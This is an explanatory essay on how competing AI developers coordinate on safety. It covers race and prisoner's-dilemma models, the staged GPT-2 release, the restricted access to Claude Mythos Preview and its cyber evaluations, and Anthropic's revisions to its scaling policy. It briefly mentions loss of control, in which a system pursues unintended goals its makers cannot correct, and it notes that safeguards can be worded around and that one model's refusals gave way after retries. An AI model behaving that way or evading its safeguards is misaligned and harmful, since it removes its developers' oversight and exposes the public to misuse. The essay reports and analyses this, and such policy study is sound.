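# Coordination between AI developers and prudent deployment: what has been proposed, tried and enforced

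## Why competing AI companies may take too little care

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each company largely decides for itself how long to test a model, who can use it and when to start selling it. Prudent deployment means putting a model into use only as far and as fast as the evidence of its safety allows. This takes time and money, and a developer that does it may lose customers to one that does not. The usual proposal for easing that pressure is coordination, in which developers make their conduct depend on one another's through agreements, shared standards or an exchange of information.

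People in the industry describe competitive pressure much as the industry's critics do. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported on a petition by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who accepted that no developer could realistically slow down alone.

### The ethical concerns

The most basic concern is that AI could harm people who never agreed to the risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, compares this to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. Some AI harms could also fall on future generations, who cannot penalise the company responsible.

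In cases of misuse, the system works as designed, but a person uses it to write malware or build a weapon. Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot correct it. The last two concerns are that the benefits of AI may go mainly to those who own it or can pay for it, and that a few companies may end up making decisions for everyone else.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the concentration of power 18%, and competition between developers 17%. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures are personal judgements,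 and there is no record of past cases to check them against. The answers about exposure and responsibility are more reliable because the experts largely agreed that users and the general public are the most exposed and that developers and governments carry most of the responsibility.

Careful release protects most against misuse. A developer that withholds a dangerous function, or gives it only to vetted users, keeps it from criminals as long as no rival offers it openly. Testing also protects bystanders by catching some faults before anyone relies on the product. Careful release protects less against loss of control, because a model can do damage inside the company that trained it before any outsider has access. In all of these cases, protecting the public requires several developers to act, because people remain exposed to the least careful company with a comparable model.

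Caution can make access more unequal when a company restricts a model to chosen users. It also does not solve the concentration of decisions, because a company that holds back a model on its own judgement is still deciding for everyone. Companies that make these decisions together may be even harder to hold to account. Addressing the concentration of decisions calls for governments, courts or some other outside authority.

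### Why the usual incentives may be too weak

Most manufacturers have selfish reasons to sell safe goods. Buyers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for injuries, and regulators can keep a product off the market. Askell and colleagues accept that AI companies face the same pressures, but argue that the pressures on them are weaker.

Markets reward safety only if buyers can recognise it. A customer cannot inspect a large neural network for faults any more than an airline passenger can inspect flight software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Developers cannot be sure how safe their models are either, because nobody can try every possible input. A company that is overconfident in its system will spend too little on making it safe.

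Liability law works poorly for harms that are spread across many people or very large. If AI-generated text gradually erodes trust in what people read online, a court will struggle to assign the damage to any one company. A disaster could cost more than the company responsible and its insurer can pay. A company can lose no more than it has, so it has reason to disregard any damage beyond that amount.

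Regulation could fill these gaps, but it requires officials who understand the technology in detail, and companies can move to a country with looser rules. Rules also take time to write, and the models change quickly. Askell and colleagues made this argument in 2019, when hardly any law dealt with AI specifically. Several laws now do, which weakens this part of the argument but doesn't refute it.

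A company with no rivals would invest in safety up to the point where the market, the courts and the regulators made it worthwhile. Once a rival is close behind, speed becomes more valuable, and moving an engineer from testing to development improves the company's place in the race. The rival then falls further behind and has a reason to make the same cut. Askell and colleagues describe how this can lead to a product so risky that winning is barely worth anything to the winner. They also ask why drug companies, which care a great deal about being first, do not behave this way. Their most plausible answer is that regulation and liability have already set a minimum level of safety in that industry.

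The picture of a race to the bottom comes from a mathematical model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built to study a race for the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, which chance determines, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If no team knows how capable anyone is, the teams settle on

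*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or on full safety when this comes to 1 or more.

Here *n* is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. The enmity *e* runs from 0, where a team does not mind a rival's success, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams produce one 80% of the time. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger. These figures depend wholly on the assumptions, above all that being first is worth so much, but it is still informative that more rivals and more hostility both make the race more dangerous.

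### Two companies, careful or hasty

A race of this sort is a collective action problem, in which each party does best by defecting, although all would do better if all cooperated. Here a company cooperates by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work and defects by failing to, and companies that cooperate can still compete over everything else. Many collective action problems between companies are good for the public. In a price war, the sellers would all prefer to stop cutting prices, and competition law exists partly to prevent them from agreeing to do so. But when companies cut safety work, the public is worse off as well.

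Suppose two companies each choose to be careful or hasty. The table shows one company's payoff, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival is careful | The rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| The company is hasty | 4 | 1 |

The numbers are invented. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same four to describe a race between nations, and warn that only their order matters. Let *p* be the company's own estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. Care then yields 3*p* on average, and haste yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Haste yields 1 more whatever the value of *p*, so the company does better with haste even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. In this situation, which game theory calls the prisoner's dilemma, both companies choose haste and receive 1 each, though they would have received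 3 each if both had been careful.

If the 4 is cut to 2, a hasty company gains less from a careful rival. The expected payoff from care is still 3*p*, but the expected payoff from haste falls to 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. The two are equal, at 1.5, when *p* is 50%, and care is better above that level. A company that thinks its rival is 80% likely to be careful expects 2.4 from care and 1.8 from haste. The better choice now depends on how much a company trusts its rival to be careful. A company that is sure its rival will be hasty still does better with haste, which gives it 1 instead of 0.

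Askell and colleagues state the general condition with letters in place of numbers. Cooperation is the better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Here *a* is the payoff when both companies are careful, *b* is the payoff to a careful company with a hasty rival, *c* is the payoff to a hasty company with a careful rival, and *d* is the payoff when both are hasty. Each of their five factors corresponds to one of the five quantities in this formula. High trust, for example, means a larger *p*. The next table starts from the version in which *c* is 2 and changes one other payoff at a time.

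| Factor | Change in the example | Trust needed before care pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Low advantage | *c* falls from 4 to 2 | above 50% |
| Shared upside, in addition | *a* rises from 3 to 4 | above 33% |
| Low exposure, in addition | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | above 33% |
| Shared downside, in addition | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | above 33% |

As long as a company gains more by undercutting a careful rival than by being careful too, it will be hasty even if it fully trusts that rival. The other factors can't do much good until someone closes the gap between *c* and *a*.

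OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors would gain little advantage by ignoring the standard, because its plugs would not fit. Electronics companies that switched to lead-free solder for the European market had low exposure to rivals who did not switch, because those rivals could not sell there. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, American power companies saw that they shared the downside of such accidents, so they set up and paid for a private inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

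### Four ways to change the numbers

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies, each of which affects some part of the formula. The simplest is to communicate the risks and benefits accurately. A company that underestimates the chance of an accident puts a 4 in the formula where the number should be lower, and one that wrongly thinks its rivals don't care about safety sets *p* too low. Hostile talk about rivals can also lower *p*, because it gives those rivals reason to expect the worst.

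Technical collaboration means joint work on problems that every developer has, such as verifying how a system will behave or assembling shared data for safety research. When several companies can use the same safety technique, each needs less time and money to take care, and so gains less by skipping precautions. Companies must do this work without breaking competition law or revealing product plans or dangerous material.

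Transparency is the direct way to raise *p*. Developers can publish how they decide on releases, admit outside visitors or pay outsiders to find flaws. The paper favors increasing openness in steps, with each company revealing a little more as the others do, so that no company gains much by backing out at any point.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half when nobody knows anyone's capability to two thirds when everybody knows everyone's, because a leader who can see a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. The two findings are compatible because the information in the model is about how capable each team is, while trust depends on how careful each team is. A developer can publish its test procedures without advertising how near it is to a breakthrough, though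 in practice a safety report on a new model tends to reveal something about both care and capability.

The last strategy is to create incentives for meeting high standards. These can be social (such as praise and criticism), financial or legal. Askell and colleagues also suggest early access to the newest computing hardware as a reward for good conduct. They think well-designed incentives could improve all five factors at once.

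### Is it really a dilemma?

A company that caused a disaster would suffer from it too, which may be enough to discourage it from rushing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the research organisation RAND, studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. It finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of harm outweighs the advantage of being first.

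The two-company example shows why. Suppose the original payoffs still apply, but haste by either company, or by both, also gives each of them an expected loss *D*, the chance of a disaster multiplied by the size of the loss it would cause. Two careful companies still get 3 each. A hasty company with a careful rival now gets 4 − *D*, the careful rival gets 0 − *D*, and two hasty companies get 1 − *D* each. Care has the higher expected payoff whenever *p*, the probability that the rival is careful, is greater than 1/*D*. If *D* is 2, the company needs to think its rival more than 50% likely to be careful. If *D* is 10, a little over 10% is enough. If *D* is below 1, the expected loss is smaller than what a company gains by being hasty when its rival is careful, so haste has the higher expected payoff even if the company is certain that its rival will be careful.

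But in the same sum, if the company is certain that its rival will be hasty, *p* is 0, and haste is better by 1 however large *D* is, because the company suffers the loss either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a full model of a race already under way and finds that a disaster which strikes all players does not affect their decision about when to deploy. A penalty on the deploying company alone would deter it, and so would an arrangement to share the winnings. Tan assumes that the loser of the race gets next to nothing, which suits a contest for AGI better than the present market, where several developers sell competing products. The disagreement with the RAND report is largely a matter of timing, since fear of a common disaster can keep a race from starting but does much less once each company assumes its rival will be hasty.

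In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a position. Paired volunteers chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward per round, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90%, and raising it from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns after their preregistered predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. Volunteers in a game may also behave differently from company boards. Still, the result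 counts against the claim that private risk is enough to keep competitors careful.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be worth much in AI, since a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If so, companies have little reason to rush. They also note that real companies compete repeatedly and can respond in the next round if a rival rushes, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. Economists have since modelled such repeated races, for example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one nation races, the other becomes more likely to race too, so it is a mistake to treat the rival's choice as fixed.

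In 2021, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) reviewed the wider literature in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*. They write that races can bring useful AI sooner, but become dangerous when a company's interest in speed conflicts with the public's interest in safety. The structure of the game alone cannot show whether that has happened, because the answer depends on the particular company and time.

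### Promises and rules

Voluntary commitments and binding rules can both keep developers careful. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, while a binding rule is a duty that a court or regulator can enforce.

In the original example, a promise to be careful may raise the rival's estimate of *p*, but it does not change the 4, apart from whatever the company would lose in reputation by breaking its word. If haste always brings a fine of 2, the 4 becomes 2 and the 1 becomes −1. Care is then the better choice even for a company that does not trust its rival at all. Enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the expected fine is 1, and the company has no reason to prefer either care or haste.

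Many arrangements fall between a bare promise and a law. Askell and colleagues compare the nuclear industry's inspectorate with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the inspectorate has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties, while Responsible Care has no such regulator behind it.

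## Releasing a model in stages or to chosen users: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can be careful without an agreement with anyone, by holding back part of what it has built. It can stage a release, publishing a model in steps and checking for harm between them, or restrict it, giving the model or some of its functions only to chosen users. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Both companies feared misuse and expected others to build something comparable before long.

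### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could write a page of coherent prose on a given subject, though it often needed a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications*, its February 2019 announcement of the model, OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce spam and automate abuse on social media. The company therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the code, and published a version less than a tenth of the size.

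Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These numbers make up the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers.

OpenAI knew some researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. In February it promised only to revisit the question in six months. The plan to publish progressively larger versions came in May, as MIT Technology Review reported that summer.

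| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program that detects GPT-2's texts |

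OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*

Teams at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute and the universities of Oregon and Texas studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public could use them. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that these partners signed non-commercial contracts or worked through a secure interface. The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of articles written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to release it. The Middlebury team trained versions of GPT-2 on extremist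 writing and found that they could produce propaganda for four ideologies.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, which OpenAI did not think was good enough for the detector to be used alone. Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 written by machines, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people. People would then have written about five out of six flagged articles. OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

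OpenAI also watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage, but no sign that anyone was building tools to do so. Solaiman and colleagues concede that state agencies and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, so this is fairly good evidence that amateurs and spammers were not building such tools, but weak evidence about governments.

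By August, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Later that month two students at Brown University published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so OpenAI's nine-month delay kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. The students had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they assembled a substitute, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

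Some researchers followed OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also replicated GPT-2, dropped his plan to publish his version after talking to other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages. No agreement required any of them to hold back. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI could rarely find out how far other groups had got, because researchers keep their results private until publication. Each group had to guess what the others would publish and when.

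*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's withholding of the model as largely negative. They considered the model nothing special and suspected OpenAI of withholding it to attract publicity. EFF, an American digital-rights group, saw risks in hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others complained of closed science because, as VentureBeat noted, the wider community could not fully verify or replicate the results. OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that AI research could not progress for long without regard to misuse.

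OpenAI replied that the field would eventually need rules about what to publish, and that somebody had to try them out. Other groups had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that later developers could learn from a complete staged release. It partly addressed the complaint about closed science by releasing sample texts and signing contracts with partners. The critics were probably right that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but nobody had studied the matter in February, and finding out was worth a few months' delay.

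### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, and in many cases also wrote the code to exploit them.

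The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also examined the model. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in April and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

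In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. However, the newer Mythos Preview also completed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

These simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but did not establish whether it could break into a well-defended one.

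Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which is also a rival developer. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, for example by searching their own code for flaws or simulating attacks on their systems, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

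By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It expected more fixes, since most of the usual 90 days before disclosure remained. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

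The large totals come from Anthropic and its partners and should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 flaws that the model had reported in open-source software and rated as serious. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Even so, software makers have confirmed and repaired many of the flaws, which is far more evidence than OpenAI could show in 2019.

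Sceptics again accused the developer of exaggerating. One of their arguments, reported by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. AISI's April and May results support the comparison, but they do not show that the ability is harmless, because OpenAI controls access to GPT-5.5 and can block people who misuse it.

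Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview on 2 June, announcing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Later that month Anthropic introduced a successor, Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners. It also developed the Claude Fable models for wider use, with safeguards that block or limit answers in risky areas. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access for qualified security professionals. By mid-November vetted life scientists could apply too, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described the newest Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model.

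### Holding back functions instead of the whole model

OpenAI made a similar split when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber ability that its safety framework calls Critical. OpenAI nevertheless began selling it that month, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though the company planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

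Selling the model widely brings in revenue and lets many more people use it for writing, research and programming. It also means that only the safeguards keep the public from using the dangerous abilities. A criminal who words a request so that it gets past them can use those abilities directly. Outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, so they couldn't try this, although someone could still have stolen a partner's account or the weights. Later in September, OpenAI did hold back a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it shelved, according to Reuters.

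### The steps of a prudent release

Before releasing a model to anyone outside the company, a careful developer measures its dangerous abilities and tries to break its safeguards, preferably with help from an outside body such as AISI. The developer then has to repeat the tests, because a model can improve between versions without a change of name, as Mythos Preview did within weeks.

The next step is to give access to a group small enough to vet. Solaiman and colleagues note that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives an example from 2022. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

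While the group uses the model, the developer watches for misuse. In 2019, OpenAI could do little more than read public forums, because people ran GPT-2 on their own machines. Anthropic can monitor use directly, and by default it requires customers of its Mythos models to accept having their data stored for 30 days for safety monitoring.

A developer that releases a model in stages needs conditions for widening access. OpenAI listed several considerations for its May 2019 release, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might publish a similar model, and evidence of actual use, but it set no threshold for any of them. In June 2026 Anthropic made general access depend on highly robust safeguards, which it had yet to develop, but did not specify how robust they had to be. Without a specified standard, the company is free to decide when it has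 met the condition.

Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that runs a model on servers it controls can cut off one customer or all of them. Anthropic had to do this in 2026, after a US government export control directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later restored Mythos 5 to some customers.

A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can copy such a model, pass it on, run it on private systems that nobody monitors, and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* make the same point about GLM-5.2, an open-weight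 model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's testers hardly needed to train away refusals in another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It refused tasks only occasionally, and asking again a few times was enough.

GPT-2 was an open-weight model too. OpenAI could not have undone any of the four stages of its release, so it had good reason to start with the smallest version. The same limit applies to legal powers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. An order to reverse a release would work on a model like Mythos 5 but would come too late for one whose weights were already public.

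### How much time a restriction buys

How long a restriction protects anyone depends on how far behind rivals are. In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. On short tasks, each testing one hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

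Counted from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, this gives a rough date for an open-weight equivalent. The table also includes Anthropic's forecast from June, which covers Mythos-class models from other companies, whether or not their weights are public.

| Estimate | Lag | When comparable models would appear |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models tested in July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
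| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 6 to 12 months from June | December 2026 to June 2027 |

The dates in the top row may be too early. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, a US government body that also tests AI models, found a similar lag in general ability and judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. But in two security evaluations cited by Axios, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at finding flaws and investigating attacks. AISI's comparison is the better guide because it covers a wider range of skills, though the disagreement is a reason not to plan on the full seven months.

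One of those evaluators, the security company Graphistry, also suspects that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, a restricted release may delay imitators somewhat longer than AISI's figures suggest, because they cannot collect outputs from a model they cannot use.

Imitations may also be cheap enough to run that an attacker with a small budget could make many attempts. A full-length run of AISI's network simulations cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

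Whether a few months are enough depends on what defenders do with them. A company that repairs its own code can fix a lot in that time. The open-source projects were worse off, since in May Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws to the maintainers. The projects were short of people to write and check repairs, so more access to the model would not have helped them much.

### Who gets protected first

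Anthropic chose which organisations could look for their own weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools. The launch partners were mostly large American technology companies, and many utilities and health care organisations had to wait until June. Even then, Anthropic had accepted only about 200 organisations, though it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

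Some inequality is unavoidable, because a model that everyone can use is also available to attackers. Anthropic's choice of partners is also reasonable, because it favoured organisations whose code many others rely on. It estimated that an attack on most of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people. When the maintainers of Linux or Firefox repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

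But this protection is uneven. An organisation that wrote its own software gains nothing from repairs to somebody else's. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that takes months to install updates may be in more danger than before. And the chosen companies gain early experience with a powerful model, which may help them against competitors. Solaiman and colleagues raised related concerns in 2019, writing that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with little computing power and that commercial sharing could create conflicts of interest.

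One remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" for this. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic suggested in April 2026 that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, but in November it was still vetting applicants through its own programmes. A government could choose with more public accountability, though it may favour its own country. When the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, access went to a set of American organisations.

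## One company's promise to stop: Anthropic's scaling policy

OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to do with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview after training them. A developer can also decide in advance what it will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous, and publish the plan as a safety framework. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a promise to stop training more capable models if its precautions fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one that depends on what its competitors do.

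### How a safety framework works

The developer first names an ability that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which its ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. It tests whether its models have reached that level. If one has, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before training the model further or releasing it.

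The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet reliable enough to be much use to an attacker.

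A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk of deliberate catastrophe beyond that already posed by search engines and textbooks, or by showing early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks.

A model can cross a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed without any improvement in training methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and to set the tests to give warning at about one-sixth of the level that worried it. If that level is 6 units, the warning comes at 1. A model tested at just under 1 unit gives no warning, but its next test comes at just under 4, which still leaves time to stop. Anthropic also planned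 to test every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can improve a model without a large new training run.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and a state could not steal them cheaply. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it.

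### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, or delaying their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". If a test triggered a warning before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic had to stop training while staff checked whether the test was too sensitive. If it was, they could write a better test and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them.

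The promise was broad, but it did not cover models already on sale, which customers would still be able to use during a pause. Later that year, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic itself judged whether the condition was met. Its staff ran the tests, and a Responsible Scaling Officer reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. No outsider had to agree that a model was below a threshold. The board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it.

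In the policy, Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also refused to count other companies' models when measuring how much danger its own added, because otherwise each company could use the others as an excuse and standards would fall. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

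### The first time it applied

Anthropic loosened some details of its promise before the promise had constrained it much. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin, saying that the science of testing could not support such an exact figure. It also admitted some lapses in the first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

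In May 2025 Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time and narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that criminals were more likely to trick a public model into helping them. This is plausible, but the company relaxed the requirement just as it came due. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

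### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could automate AI research, for example, the recommendations call for security that would probably hold against well-resourced attackers, while Anthropic's own plan is to carry out ambitious security research.

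An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay. The first two rows of this table apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
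| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
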